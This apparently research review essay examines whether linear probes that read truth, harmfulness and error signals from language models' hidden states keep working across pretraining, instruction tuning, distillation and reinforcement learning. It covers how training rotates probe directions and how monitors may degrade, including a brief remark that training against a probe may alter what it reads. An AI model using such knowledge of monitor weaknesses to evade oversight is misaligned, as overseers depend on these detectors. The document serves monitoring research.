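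It is also unclear what the probe detects at step 256. The model's perplexity is above 1,400, so it has learned little beyond which words are common. The probe could be learning which words tend to come before surprising ones. That might be possible even with random weights, because the hidden states still carry information about the words. A measurement at step 0 would settle this, but the series starts at step 256. Carmichael's random baseline doesn't test this possibility, because it uses an untrained probe on a trained model.

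Each score comes from a newly fitted probe, often at a different layer, so the table measures how well the signal can be decoded at each checkpoint but not whether its direction stays the same. The signal at the end of training may therefore not be the one at the beginning. Applying the probe from step 256 to the later checkpoints would show whether the 1B model recovered its old signal or developed a new one.

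"Erased" may be too strong for the 1.4B model as well, because the controlled correlation also falls when a model's confidence becomes a better predictor of loss. The model's better perplexity fits this explanation, but the larger Pythia models presumably predict text better still, and they kept more of the signal. Recording how well confidence alone predicts loss at each checkpoint would help distinguish the two explanations.

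### Does the architecture decide?

Carmichael argues that, within the Pythia suite, architecture determines whether training preserves the signal. But the models with 24 layers are also the only ones with 16 heads, so we can't tell from the suite whether depth, the number of heads or the combination is responsible. Models with 32 or 36 layers and 32 or 40 heads do well, so having more layers or heads isn't harmful in itself. The learning rate also varies with model size, so the runs differ in more than architecture.

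The statistical evidence is weaker than it looks. Without the deduplicated run, there are 28 ways to pick two of the eight models, and the 410M and 1.4B models are the pair with the largest gap from the rest. Carmichael reports this as p = 0.036, or 1 in 28. But any two lowest-scoring models would have given the same p-value, so it means little unless the grouping was chosen before the results were known. A more informative figure is the probability that the two lowest-scoring models would have matching layer and head counts by chance. Two of the 28 pairs match (410M with 1.4B, and 2.8B with 6.9B), so that probability is 1 in 14.

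The deduplicated 1.4B run finished within 0.006 of the other, separate run of the same architecture, so the final score seems repeatable despite the swings during training.

Outside the Pythia suite, models with the same basic shape get very different scores:

| Layers, heads and width | Model | Controlled correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 24, 16 and 1,024 | Pythia-410M | 0.105 |
| 24, 16 and 1,024 | GPT-2 Medium | 0.290 |
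| 32, 32 and 4,096 | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.093 |
| 32, 32 and 4,096 | Pythia-6.9B | 0.240 |
| 32, 32 and 4,096 | Mistral 7B | 0.313 |

GPT-2 Medium has a strong signal, even though it has the same 24 layers and 16 heads that go with a weak signal in Pythia. Carmichael accepts that the training recipe affects which architectures lose the signal, and limits the causal claim to Pythia. Even there, the evidence shows at most that this combination of layers and heads did badly under one recipe. Carmichael also acknowledges that it is unknown why the 1B model recovered after step 16,000 and the 1.4B model did not. A much better test would be to train models that differ only in depth or only in the number of heads, several times each, with more checkpoints between steps 8,000 and 128,000.

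### What "set in pretraining" can mean

The answer depends on what the signal is supposed to predict. Llama 3.1 8B has one of the lowest scores on Carmichael's measure, but Bao and colleagues could perfectly separate true and false statements about animals in the same model. In Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, the controlled correlation with token loss stays between 0.21 and 0.28 with no clear trend, while the error of Wu and Wei's truth probes falls steadily as the models grow. A model can therefore lose most of the signal that predicts token loss beyond what its own confidence predicts, and still represent whether a statement is true.

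There is good evidence that pretraining creates the signal for whether simple statements are true. Probes found almost no such signal in a randomly initialized Llama model, but they work well on base models, which have had no post-training. In Pythia-6.9B, the signal was still growing well past the middle of pretraining.

It is harder to argue that the signal for token loss is fixed in pretraining. The signal was readable after 0.2% of the training steps, but in one model it faded, returned and faded again. A base model's score therefore depends partly on when its pretraining ended. The evidence also does not show that the architecture fixes the outcome before training begins.

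None of these results covers whether the answers a model writes itself are correct, which is what a deployed detector usually has to predict. Very early checkpoints are poorly suited to testing this because they get nearly everything wrong, leaving too few correct answers for a reliable AUROC.

Pythia-1B's score rose by 0.04 over its last 31 billion tokens of pretraining. If post-training changed a model's score by a similar amount, more pretraining might have done the same. Measuring the last few pretraining checkpoints, not just the final one, shows how much the score was already changing before post-training. For a model such as Olmo 3, whose midtraining overlaps with post-training in content, it makes sense to include checkpoints from before midtraining.

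## Comparing base models with their fine-tuned versions

The most direct way to look for an effect of post-training is to compare a base model with its fine-tuned version. The two usually have the same layers and hidden-state size, so a researcher can apply a probe fitted to one directly to the other. Three tests are possible, and they can give different results for the same pair of models.

### Refitting, transfer and cosine

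- Refitting. Train a new probe on the fine-tuned model, using the same statements and the same number of labels as for the base model. Comparing the two probes, each on its own model, tests decodability.
- Transfer. Apply the base model's probe, unchanged, to the fine-tuned model, and compare its score with that of the refitted probe. The difference is the cost of not refitting.
- Cosine. Compute the direction in both models and measure the angle between them. This tests whether the direction moved, but not whether the movement matters for detection.

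In the earlier toy case, with equal spread in every direction and a separation of s = 2 (often written d′), a probe has an AUROC of 0.92. If post-training rotates the direction by 53 degrees, so that its cosine with the old one is 0.6, and changes nothing else, a refitted probe still scores 0.92. The old probe measures only the part of the gap along its own direction, so its separation falls to 2 × 0.6 = 1.2 and its AUROC to Φ(1.2/√2) = 0.80, although the hidden states contain as much information as before. After a 30-degree rotation, the old probe would still score 0.89.

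This link between angle and AUROC depends on the equal spread. In the table, each hidden state has two numbers that vary independently. The old probe uses only the first, which has a standard deviation of 1. The cosine is 0.6 in every row.

| Gap between the averages after training | Spread of the second number | Old probe | Refitted probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 and 1.6 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| 2.0 and 2.67 | 4 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
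| 1.2 and 1.6 | 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.99 |

In the second row, the averages have moved far apart on a number so noisy that even a refitted probe improves little by using it. In the third row, the second number is very precise, so refitting helps a lot. The cosine can't distinguish these cases, and only the other two tests show what happened to detection.

The transferred probe also needs to be compared with a probe refitted on the fine-tuned model. If fine-tuning strengthens the signal, raising s from 2 to 2.5, but turns its direction to a cosine of 0.8 with the original, the old probe's separation is still 2.5 × 0.8 = 2. It scores 0.92 on both models, as if the direction had not changed, but a refitted probe would score 0.96 on the fine-tuned model.

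As with pretraining checkpoints, label counts matter when comparing old and new probes. An old probe trained on 10,000 labels could beat a new one trained on 500 even if the direction had changed substantially. That would be a good reason for a developer with few labels to keep the old probe, but the old probe's better performance isn't evidence that the direction stayed the same.

Noise can also make cosines misleading. If the hidden states have 4,096 numbers with equal spread, s is 2, and each average comes from 500 answers, two independent estimates of the same direction have an expected cosine of only about 0.20. This rises to about 0.71 with 5,000 answers per average. The problem is usually smaller in practice because real hidden states vary mostly along far fewer axes. When both models process the same texts, they may share some of the noise, which raises the cosine instead. Estimating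 the direction twice in one model, from separate halves of the data, shows how high a cosine to expect when nothing has changed.

The other problem is that a few very large values in the hidden states can dominate the cosine. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) found raw cosines between 0.63 and 0.99 for a single pair of models, depending on which part of the data was left out. Dividing each hidden-state value by its standard deviation in the base model brought the estimates into close agreement, with an average of 0.82.

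### Truth directions after instruction tuning

Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, ran all three tests on simple true and false statements. They compared the base model Llama-3.1-8B with Meta's Instruct version, which went through all of its post-training stages, and with a Tülu 3 version that had only SFT. They also compared the base and Instruct versions of Mistral-7B.

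Du and colleagues computed the probe as the difference between the average hidden states for true and false statements, taken at the last token in one middle layer. They fitted it on five topics and tested it on a sixth. The table shows the percentage of statements each probe classified correctly in the Llama models.

| Test topic | Base model, own probe | SFT, own probe | SFT, base probe | Instruct, own probe | Instruct, base probe |
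|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countries of cities | 81.1 | 84.5 | 85.3 | 94.7 | 95.9 |
| Spanish words | 97.2 | 98.5 | 98.9 | 95.2 | 98.9 |
| Homes of inventors | 92.7 | 92.0 | 93.1 | 88.7 | 92.2 |
| Classes of animals | 97.2 | 96.0 | 95.6 | 98.8 | 96.5 |
| Symbols of elements | 92.0 | 94.9 | 97.0 | 96.2 | 95.1 |
| Scientific facts | 77.1 | 77.6 | 77.7 | 82.5 | 80.9 |

Using the base model's probe in place of a fine-tuned model's own never lowered accuracy by more than 2.3 percentage points. On Mistral's Instruct model, it lowered accuracy by at most 0.2 points, and on two topics it raised it by more than 4. Du and colleagues also report high cosine similarity between the directions of the base, SFT and Instruct models. The transfer results are stronger evidence, because the directions were calculated from unscaled hidden states, where a few large values could have raised the cosine similarity.

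The base model's truth direction can also be used to steer the fine-tuned model. The models read four statements marked TRUE or FALSE and then judged a fifth. The researchers tried to flip the verdict by adding the truth direction to the hidden states in several layers, or subtracting it. They measured the model's probability of TRUE minus its probability of FALSE, and reported the shift in this difference as a fraction of the largest possible shift. For example, if the difference for false statements rises from −0.8 to 0.7, the shift is 1.5 out of a possible 1.8, or 0.83. In Llama's Instruct model, the model's own direction achieved between 0.62 and 0.88, depending on the topic, and the base model's direction between 0.66 and 0.90. The two never differed by more than 0.04.

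The same methods can also find a direction that changed in post-training. Du and colleagues repeated the steering with a direction for refusing requests. Adding Instruct's own refusal direction made it refuse all of the harmless test requests, while adding the base model's direction made it refuse 8%. Directions from the base model therefore don't all work after post-training, so the success with truth isn't just a general property of such directions.

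The refusal results also show that cosine similarity predicts transfer poorly. The base model's refusal direction had a very low cosine similarity with the SFT model's, but adding it made the SFT model refuse 85% of harmless requests. Removing it did not change how often the SFT model refused harmful requests.

Changes in the models' answers can't explain the truth results, because the statements and labels were the same for every model. Prompt format probably can't either, because the models got the same prompts. But the paper describes those prompts inconsistently, with four worked examples before each statement in the main text and bare statements in an appendix. Poulis and colleagues found that asking a model to judge a statement can rotate its truth direction by almost 90 degrees, so the result may hold for only one of these formats.

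The table is weaker evidence about decodability. In 12 of the 18 comparisons across both model families, the base model's probe did better than the fine-tuned model's probe. This can happen because each probe was tested on a topic it hadn't been trained on, so a model's own probe doesn't set an upper limit on performance. A probe trained and tested within one topic might have detected information that both probes missed.

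Another gap is that Du and colleagues left out a Mistral model trained with SFT only, because it did no better than guessing in the probe experiments. If its own probe failed, SFT may have made truth harder to decode in that model, which would be evidence against preservation. A lack of knowledge doesn't seem to fully explain the failure, since the same model judged statements about cities well in another of their experiments.

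The study also can't separate the effects of successive training stages, because Meta's Instruct model wasn't trained from the Tülu SFT model. The difference between 84.5% and 94.7% on cities is between two separate fine-tunings of the same base model.

### Probes that survive a rotation

Du and colleagues found directions that had barely moved. A harder test is whether a probe still works after the direction has clearly rotated. Tsatsos ran that test on probes for harmful requests, which don't measure reliability but raise the same problem when a model changes. The study used four base models and two successors of each: the developer's instruction-tuned model and a DeepSeek-R1 distilled model. DeepSeek made the distilled models by training the base models on 800,000 samples curated with the reasoning model R1.

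The probe learned to separate 200 unsafe prompts from 250 safe ones, which often use the same alarming words (for example, "How can I kill a Python process?"). It was tested only on types of prompt that were not in its training data. All the models received the prompts as plain text without a chat format, so a difference in format can't explain the results.

| Base model | Successor | Rotation | Base probe on base | Base probe on successor | Successor's own probe |
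|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Distilled | 35° | 0.878 | 0.875 | 0.881 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Instruct | 34° | 0.878 | 0.872 | 0.899 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Distilled | 35° | 0.908 | 0.897 | 0.930 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Instruct | 24° | 0.908 | 0.925 | 0.948 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Distilled | 31° | 0.899 | 0.903 | 0.923 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Instruct | 17° | 0.899 | 0.926 | 0.951 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Distilled | 31° | 0.931 | 0.942 | 0.958 |
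| Qwen2.5-32B | Instruct | 17° | 0.931 | 0.938 | 0.948 |

Tsatsos finds that the old probe scores at most 0.011 lower on the successor than on the base model. It scores lower than the successor's own probe in all eight cases, by 0.006 to 0.033. The first comparison can reassure a developer that an existing monitor still works, while the second shows that the old probe no longer captures everything a linear probe can read. The differences are small, and some are smaller than their uncertainty.

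In the distilled models, the old probe kept 88% to 98% of the successor's separation between classes. The rotation would have left it only 82% to 86% if the spread were equal in every direction. Part of the rotation may lie along directions that don't affect the probe's output, as in the second row of the earlier example. This explanation is tentative because the instruction-tuned models showed no consistent pattern.

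A rotation of 35 degrees is also unremarkable. Tsatsos built 38 other directions from labels unrelated to safety, such as whether the prompt starts with "How", and distillation rotated them by similar amounts. The rotation therefore seems to reflect a general change in the hidden states. A study that finds a similar rotation in a reliability direction needs controls like these to show that post-training specifically altered the reliability signal.

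The old probe ranked prompts about as well on the distilled models as on the base models, but reusing its default cut-off would cause many more false alarms on some distilled models. On a second set of prompts, its AUROC changed by between −0.015 and +0.042 after distillation. At the default cut-off, it flagged 29% to 42% of harmless but alarming prompts on the base models and 38% to 68% on the distilled ones.

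It is less clear how far this result applies to answer reliability. Whether a request is harmful depends only on the request, so the labels stay the same when the model changes, but whether a model makes an error also depends on the model. Some of the harmfulness signal is also present in the wording. A classifier that used only the text scored 0.728 on the first set of prompts and 0.640 on the second, compared with 0.669 to 0.840 for the base models' probes. Any successor probably has to represent a prompt's wording, so the part of the probe that depends on wording should transfer easily.

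Even tools that don't depend on labels don't always transfer from a base model to its fine-tuned version. Tsatsos cites work by Kissane and colleagues on sparse autoencoders, which break hidden states into features. An autoencoder trained on the base version of Mistral-7B worked almost as well on the chat version as one trained on the chat version itself, but the same approach worked poorly for an early Gemma model. Successful transfer also means little if the hidden states have barely changed, so Tsatsos left out models trained only with reinforcement learning, whose hidden states were almost identical to the base models'.

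### Predicting a model's own errors

*Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (Yeom, Sok and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a probe can predict a model's own wrong answers, which neither of the two studies above did. It compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of four Qwen3.5 models. Each model answered 1,000 multiple-choice questions, and a newly fitted probe read its hidden state just before the first token of the answer. This refitting test can show a change in how well wrong answers can be predicted, but not a change in the direction that encodes the signal.

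Yeom and colleagues report that last-layer probes did better in the instruction-tuned model than in the base model at all four sizes, by 0.08 AUROC on average. But the scores in their tables show a smaller and less consistent advantage.

| Model size | Middle layer, before answering: base / Instruct | Last layer, before answering: base / Instruct | Last layer, after one token: base / Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
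| 0.8B | 0.503 / 0.624 | 0.602 / 0.637 | 0.610 / 0.626 |
| 2B | 0.553 / 0.718 | 0.691 / 0.716 | 0.771 / 0.730 |
| 4B | 0.742 / 0.838 | 0.750 / 0.798 | 0.784 / 0.819 |
| 9B | 0.747 / 0.848 | 0.844 / 0.835 | 0.843 / 0.830 |
| Average | 0.636 / 0.757 | 0.722 / 0.747 | 0.752 / 0.751 |

At the last layer, instruction-tuned models have an average advantage of 0.025 before answering, but the largest base model is slightly ahead of its tuned version. With 1,000 questions, a difference of 0.025 in a single pair of models could easily be noise. At the middle layer, the tuned models' advantage is 0.12 and appears at every model size. After the models produce one token, the last-layer averages for base and tuned models are equal.

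The signal therefore seems to appear in earlier layers and at earlier tokens in the instruction-tuned models than in the base models. Yeom and colleagues also describe it as "front-loaded". A researcher who tested only the middle layer before the answer would conclude that post-training greatly strengthened the signal, while one who tested only the last layer a token later would conclude that post-training had no effect. Researchers would have to search several layers and tokens in both kinds of model before claiming that base models contain less information about their errors.

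The prompt may explain part of the difference in timing. On a separate set of short-answer questions, the base models tended to begin with line breaks, to which the 2B and 4B models gave a probability of at least 93%. The instruction-tuned models usually started with the answer. If the base models also tended to begin with line breaks on the multiple-choice questions, their hidden states just before the first token were producing a line break, and they may have chosen an answer later. Worked examples that end in the same answer format might get the base models to answer immediately, which would make the comparison fairer.

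Yeom and colleagues argue that output format can't be the whole explanation, because the instruction-tuned models already have an advantage of 0.01 to 0.09 at the first layer. But the first layer does very little processing, so its hidden states mostly reflect the words of the prompt. An advantage there could mean that the instruction-tuned models' mistakes are easier to predict from the question. The probe was refitted for each model and scored on that model's own errors, so a change in the errors can raise AUROC without a change in the signal. Running the same set of answers through both models would test this.

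### Why the output comparison is misleading

Yeom and colleagues found a much larger gap in the models' outputs. When they used the probability a model gave to the correct option to predict whether its answer was right, the scores were 0.974 to 0.999 for the instruction-tuned models and 0.558 to 0.748 for the base models, an average gap of 0.29. They conclude that instruction tuning acts partly on the hidden states but substantially on how the model turns them into output.

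The method requires knowing the correct option in advance, so it can't serve as an error detector. It is also nearly circular. Suppose a model divides all of its probability among four options and chooses the most probable one. The correct option then has a probability of at least 0.25 when the model is right and at most 0.5 when it's wrong. If the model usually puts most of its probability on one option, the correct option's probabilities in the two cases hardly overlap, and the AUROC is close to 1 even if the model has no information about which of its answers are wrong. A base model that gives much of its probability to line breaks can score far lower just because the amount left for the options varies from question to question.

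A fairer measure is the probability of the text the model generated, which can be calculated without knowing the correct answer. Yeom and colleagues report this for short-answer questions. The smaller Qwen base models got at most 3% of these questions right, so they can't be compared with their fine-tuned versions, but five other pairs had similar accuracy before and after tuning.

| Model | Accuracy: base / Instruct | AUROC of generated-token probability: base / Instruct |
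|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 13.1% / 14.8% | 0.755 / 0.735 |
| Llama 3B | 26.8% / 31.4% | 0.781 / 0.776 |
| Llama 8B | 31.7% / 32.8% | 0.812 / 0.740 |
| Llama 70B | 37.5% / 44.7% | 0.745 / 0.719 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 34.3% / 36.4% | 0.776 / 0.705 |

On this measure, the base model flags its own errors better in all five pairs, by 0.04 on average. So the 0.29 gap in favor of instruction tuning doesn't carry over to a usable detector.

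The wrong answers suggest a reason. Models sometimes give the correct answer a substantial probability but still start with a different one. In one of the paper's examples, the correct answer is Saint Basil's Cathedral. Its probability is split among several first tokens, including "Saint" at 0.244 and "St" at 0.115, so the model starts with "Mos", at 0.312. Yeom and colleagues collected similar errors where the correct answer had a total probability of at least 0.2. The average probability of the wrong first token was 0.31 in the base version of Qwen2.5-72B and 0.57 in the instruction-tuned version. For Llama 70B, the averages were 0.33 and 0.49.

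If tuning makes a model more confident both when it is right and when it is wrong, its confidence becomes less useful for detecting errors. That would be a change in readout, and it is not clear which part of the model causes it. Du and colleagues examined "entropy neurons", which make a model's output more or less confident without changing which token ranks highest. These neurons were largely the same in base and post-trained models, so they don't seem to explain the change in confidence.

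### How a stable direction can carry a stronger signal

Fine-tuning can make a signal easier to decode without changing its direction, because decodability depends on how well the classes separate along that direction. If the gap between the class averages grows from 2 to 3 standard deviations along the same direction, the cosine similarity between the old and new directions stays at 1, while the AUROC of both the old probe and a new one rises from 0.92 to 0.98. The same happens if the gap stays the same and the noise along that direction shrinks.

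The results of refitting and transfer make it possible to split a gain in decodability into two parts:

total gain = (old probe on new model − old probe on base model) + (new probe on new model − old probe on new model).

The first part of the gain is available with the old probe, while the second requires fitting a new one. In Tsatsos's study, decodability rose by 0.052 in the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-14B, with 0.027 available from the old probe and another 0.025 from refitting. In the distilled Llama, decodability rose by 0.022, but only because refitting added 0.033. The old probe performed worse by 0.011.

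Post-training may also add information that the base model's probe doesn't detect. In another experiment, Du and colleagues copied hidden states between models to test whether a state from a true statement could change the verdict on a false one. Copying from the base model to the post-trained model almost always worked, but copying the other way often failed. They conclude that the old representations of facts still work after post-training and that new ones have developed alongside them. Transferring a probe from the base model tests only the old representations, so it makes sense to transfer probes in both directions.

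Higher accuracy doesn't always mean better separation. On statements about cities, the base model's probe was right 81% of the time on the base model and 96% of the time on Llama's Instruct model. The signal may have grown stronger along an unchanged direction. But the probe's formula has no adjustable offset, so a shift in all the scores could also have raised accuracy without improving the ranking. Reporting AUROC as well would distinguish between these explanations.

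A probe may also score higher after post-training because the model has learned more facts. Suppose a probe ranks the true version of a statement above the false one 95% of the time when the model has learned the fact, and 50% of the time when it hasn't. If the model has learned 60% of the facts, the probe ranks 77% of the pairs correctly. If post-training raises that share to 80%, the probe ranks 86% correctly, even though the model represents truth the same way as before.

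To rule this out, a researcher can keep only the facts that both models already know. Wu and Wei applied a similar filter when building a sycophancy dataset, keeping a fact only if a small Qwen model answered yes to the true version and no to the false one. About one pair in eight passed. A filter this strict leaves mostly easy facts, on which both probes may score close to 1. Reporting results with and without the filter would show how much of a gain comes from knowledge.

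## Following the signal through reinforcement learning and confidence training

Comparing a base model with its finished chat version can't show which stage of post-training caused a difference. For reinforcement learning, a better method is to repeat the same probe test on checkpoints saved during the run. Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, did this to test the "sharpening" hypothesis, which holds that RLVR makes a model more likely to give its best solutions first but doesn't give it new ones. They conclude that RLVR changes the model's outputs but not its internal representation of reasoning errors.

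### Thirteen checkpoints from one run

Bangera and Gupta compared 13 checkpoints of OLMo-2-1B, an open model with 1 billion parameters, taken every 200 steps of RLVR from step 200 to step 2,600. On GSM8K, the model's first-try accuracy rose from 58.0% to 61.3%. With 256 attempts per problem, the share of problems it solved at least once rose from 94.5% to 96.9%, a gain of three problems out of the 128 in that test.

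To test the hidden states, the researchers took worked solutions that reached the right answer and planted an error in an early step. They added 3 to a number, swapped the arithmetic operator or rescaled a result. The model then wrote the rest of the solution. Probes read the hidden states at six positions, from the altered number to the final answer. The researchers chose in advance to base the main result on layer 11, at the number in the later step that depends on the altered one.

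When the error was an added 3, newly fitted probes scored between 0.798 and 0.840 across the 13 checkpoints, a spread of 0.042. The spreads for the other two errors were 0.032 and 0.033. All three are smaller than the margin of error for a single score, about ±0.044 at 95% confidence, and Bangera and Gupta treat this as evidence that the signal didn't change.

They also ran a positive control to show that their method can detect a real change. They trained a probe to tell early checkpoints from late ones, using hidden states from unaltered solutions. It scored 0.93 at the final answer token and close to chance at the reasoning steps, so RLVR did change the hidden states at the answer, and the method detected it. But telling two checkpoints apart is a different task from detecting errors. A closer control would weaken the error signal by a known amount, for example by shrinking the gap between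 the class averages by 10%, and check whether the error probe's score drops.

Two features of the setup limit what the probe scores mean. The first is that the probe's target is planted errors. It scored 0.998 at the altered number, probably because the wrong number is in the text. Goel and colleagues' results showed that finding planted errors isn't the same as predicting wrong answers, so a stable score here doesn't show what happens to the signal for a model's own mistakes.

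The number of labels may also limit the scores. In a follow-up with about 208 solutions of one type instead of 174, the scores were about 0.10 higher. If a fifth more data can raise them that much, the main scores probably understate the signal.

### Why "no detected change" is weaker than "no change"

The confidence interval is the wrong benchmark for the spread between the highest and lowest of the 13 AUROC estimates. If the true AUROC never changed and the estimates had independent errors, that spread would average 3.3 standard errors. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, so the expected spread is about 1.7 half-widths, or 0.075 here. The observed spread is 0.042, well below that.

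The likely reason is that the errors aren't independent. The checkpoints solve problems from the same test set, so a batch that is easy for the probe raises every score. The interval of ±0.044 includes this shared variation, but it mostly cancels out in the differences between checkpoints. If the errors had a correlation of about 0.7, noise alone would account for the observed spread. The data are therefore consistent with no change, but a spread smaller than the half-width doesn't establish it.

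The R² of 0.345 that Bangera and Gupta report for the rescaled results is also weak evidence of drift, though they describe the drift as indistinguishable from zero. If this R² comes from an ordinary straight-line fit to the 13 scores, its p-value is about 0.035. That wouldn't survive a correction for testing three kinds of error, and the implied change over the whole run is only about 0.02.

In the follow-up, the researchers probed five checkpoints at all 17 levels of the model, counting the input embeddings as one. They called a level unchanged if its spread was below two half-widths, and 16 of the 17 passed. If they had required a spread below one half-width, as in the main result, only nine would have passed, none of them from layer 11 upward. By chance alone, five independent estimates would have an average spread of about 1.2 half-widths, and the spreads in these last six layers were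 1.3 to 2.4. This is weak evidence of a change, but it suggests that these layers are the place to look for one.

A better analysis would score both checkpoints on the same set of solutions and take the difference in AUROC, then repeat this on many random resamples of the problems to get an interval for the difference. Chance variation that affects both checkpoints would then mostly cancel out.

To support a claim of no change, the researcher also needs an equivalence margin, the largest change that would be too small to matter, chosen before seeing the results. The usual test accepts equivalence at the 5% level if the whole 90% interval for the difference lies inside the margin. These are invented results for a margin of ±0.03:

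| Estimated change | 90% interval | Change detected? | Equivalent within ±0.03? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | −0.010 to 0.014 | No | Yes |
| 0.005 | −0.040 to 0.050 | No | No |
| 0.015 | 0.005 to 0.025 | Yes | Yes |
| 0.050 | 0.020 to 0.080 | Yes | No |

The first two rows would both count as "no detected change", but only the first is evidence that the signal stayed the same. In the third row, the signal changed, but by too little to matter.

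The OLMo-2 run might well pass such a test. If all the observed spread is noise, a straight line fitted to the 13 checkpoints would estimate the total change to within about 0.02. Bangera and Gupta have released their probe outputs and hidden states, so someone could check this without rerunning the model.

How small the margin should be depends partly on how large a change to expect, and here RLVR had little effect on the answers. If it improved the signal only for the 3.3% of problems that the model newly gets right, and took the probe from chance (0.5) to perfect (1.0) on them, the overall AUROC would rise by 0.033 × 0.5, or less than 0.02. The signal could therefore have improved as much as the model's behavior did, and the change would still be within the noise.

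### What happens before the first checkpoint

The series begins at step 200 of RLVR, after SFT and DPO had changed the model. It includes neither the base model nor the model that entered RLVR, so the comparison leaves out any change during the earlier stages or the first 200 steps of RLVR.

*Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) shows how much this could matter. Its prompts assign a word to each of several names, add distracting text, and then ask for the word assigned to one of the names. The paper tests whether a probe can recover that word from the hidden state at the end of the question. The probe recovers the correct answer rather than predicting whether the model's answer is wrong, so it doesn't provide a reliability signal, but it allows the same comparison between stages.

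The base version of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 failed 194 of 400 trials. It failed 58 after SFT, 49 after DPO and 48 after RLVR. The probe's accuracy rose from 0.787 to 0.953 with SFT and then leveled off. If a reliability signal followed the same course, a study that began after SFT and DPO would find little change, even though post-training as a whole had changed the signal a lot.

This also weakens Bangera and Gupta's practical advice. They expect an error detector trained on the base model to transfer across RLVR checkpoints, but they fitted a new probe at every checkpoint and never tested a base model. Their positive control gives some indirect support for transfer within the run, because early and late hidden states are unlikely to have moved far apart if a probe can't distinguish them. At the final answer token, where they clearly differ, new probes still detected the planted errors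 at 0.96, with a spread of 0.021. The most telling test would be to apply an old probe there without refitting it.

### An old probe that lost accuracy

Ravulapalli and Chadha did run a transfer test, on a version of Olmo 3 with 7 billion parameters that went from pretraining directly to reinforcement learning on code. The training method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), generates several responses to each prompt and gives each response the weight

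A = (its reward − the group's average reward) / (the group's standard deviation).

Training makes responses with a positive weight more likely and those with a negative weight less likely. If two of eight responses are correct, each correct one gets a weight of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If all eight are correct, every reward equals the average, so every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt.

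Over 2,400 steps of this training, the model got worse at the word-matching task. With ten names in the prompt, its accuracy fell from 0.590 to 0.510 on 300 trials. A newly fitted probe showed no detected trend, which would suggest that the model kept the information and stopped using it properly. But another analysis in the same paper compares a probe fitted once to the base model with probes refitted at each checkpoint:

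| Probe | Accuracy on base model | Accuracy at end of run |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted to the base model | 0.864 | 0.714 |
| Refitted at each checkpoint | 0.864 | 0.792 |

Here the refitted probe's performance does decline (p = 0.012), and the paper doesn't explain why one analysis finds a clear trend and the other finds none. Until that discrepancy is explained, the run isn't good evidence that decodability held steady.

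The old probe lost 0.150, while a refitted probe lost 0.072, so keeping the old probe accounts for the other 0.078. Ravulapalli and Chadha warn against reading the 0.072 as lost information and the 0.078 as rotation. For example, a refitted probe might recover more with extra labels, which would shrink the 0.072.

The result is a counterexample to the idea that a base model's probe will generally keep working after reinforcement learning. The evidence is limited because it covers one run and a different kind of signal, and the raw data aren't yet public. The model was rewarded for code, so nothing in the training encouraged it to keep its ability to match words with names. A reliability signal for coding answers might be better preserved under the same reward, or it might change more because the reward acts on it directly.

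### A direction that turned while the probe stayed perfect

In *Beyond Fixed Directions*, Nabi (2026) measured how far GRPO moves a direction that separates mathematics problems from trivia questions. The study compared Qwen3-0.6B, which has 28 layers, with a public version that a third party had trained with GRPO on GSM8K, using 200 questions of each type and of similar length. A new probe for each version separated the two types perfectly (AUROC 1.00). But the cosine similarity between the directions before and after GRPO averaged only 0.45 across layers, and was 0.17 in one middle layer.

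Nabi concludes that the information survived and its geometry changed. The information's survival is unsurprising because the two groups are easy to separate. A classifier using only word frequencies scored 0.991, and nearly any working language model will represent whether its input is a mathematics problem or a trivia question.

The second part needs two more checks. One would measure how much the direction varies without any training. Nabi has a rough version. Within the original model, two estimates of the direction, the difference between the class averages and the weights of a fitted probe, had an average cosine of 0.85, although both separated the groups perfectly. A cosine of 0.45 is well below that, so the direction probably did move, but a split-half comparison would give a better baseline.

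The other check is to apply the old direction to the new model, which Nabi didn't do. The old direction might still work when the groups are this easy to separate. If their means are six standard deviations apart and the spread is equal in every direction, a probe with a cosine of 0.45 to the best direction still separates them by 2.7 standard deviations, which gives an AUROC of 0.97. For a reliability signal with a separation of two standard deviations, the same rotation would lower the AUROC from 0.92 to 0.74.

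It is also unclear how typical this much movement is. By the final layer, the average cosine between the two models' hidden states for the same input had dropped to 0.49. Tsatsos, by contrast, left out models trained only with reinforcement learning because their hidden states had hardly changed. Different training recipes may explain the difference, but Nabi doesn't know how the public checkpoint was trained. The hidden states also moved as a whole, so this rotation, like those Tsatsos measured, may not be specific to mathematics or trivia.

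All of these runs rewarded the answers and ignored the probe. Training a model against a probe may alter what the probe reads.

### What reinforcement learning does to output confidence

The effects on calibration are easier to see, but most of the studies measure only the output. They usually report expected calibration error (ECE), which is computed by grouping answers by confidence, finding the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averaging the gaps, weighted by group size. A group with 90% average confidence and 60% accuracy has a gap of 0.30.

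Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics with GRPO and tracked the confidence implied by its token probabilities. On problems from AIME, a difficult mathematics competition for high-school students, average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. The variance fell from 0.006 to about 0.001, so nearly all answers had similarly high confidence by the end.

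They describe this as worsening calibration, but their averages over five sets of problems are mixed:

| | Before GRPO | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 49.0% | 60.4% |
| Expected calibration error | 0.311 | 0.248 |
| Calibration error where the model is overconfident | 0.312 | 0.362 |
| AUROC of confidence for correct answers | 0.796 | 0.749 |

The overall error fell because accuracy rose. Ma and colleagues therefore rely on the third row, which counts only groups whose confidence exceeds their accuracy. By their definition, this number can't exceed the overall error, but in the table it does. Presumably they averaged over only the overconfident groups, in which case the number can rise just because mildly overconfident groups dropped out of the average. The fall in AUROC is better evidence that confidence became worse at predicting errors, although the errors themselves also changed.

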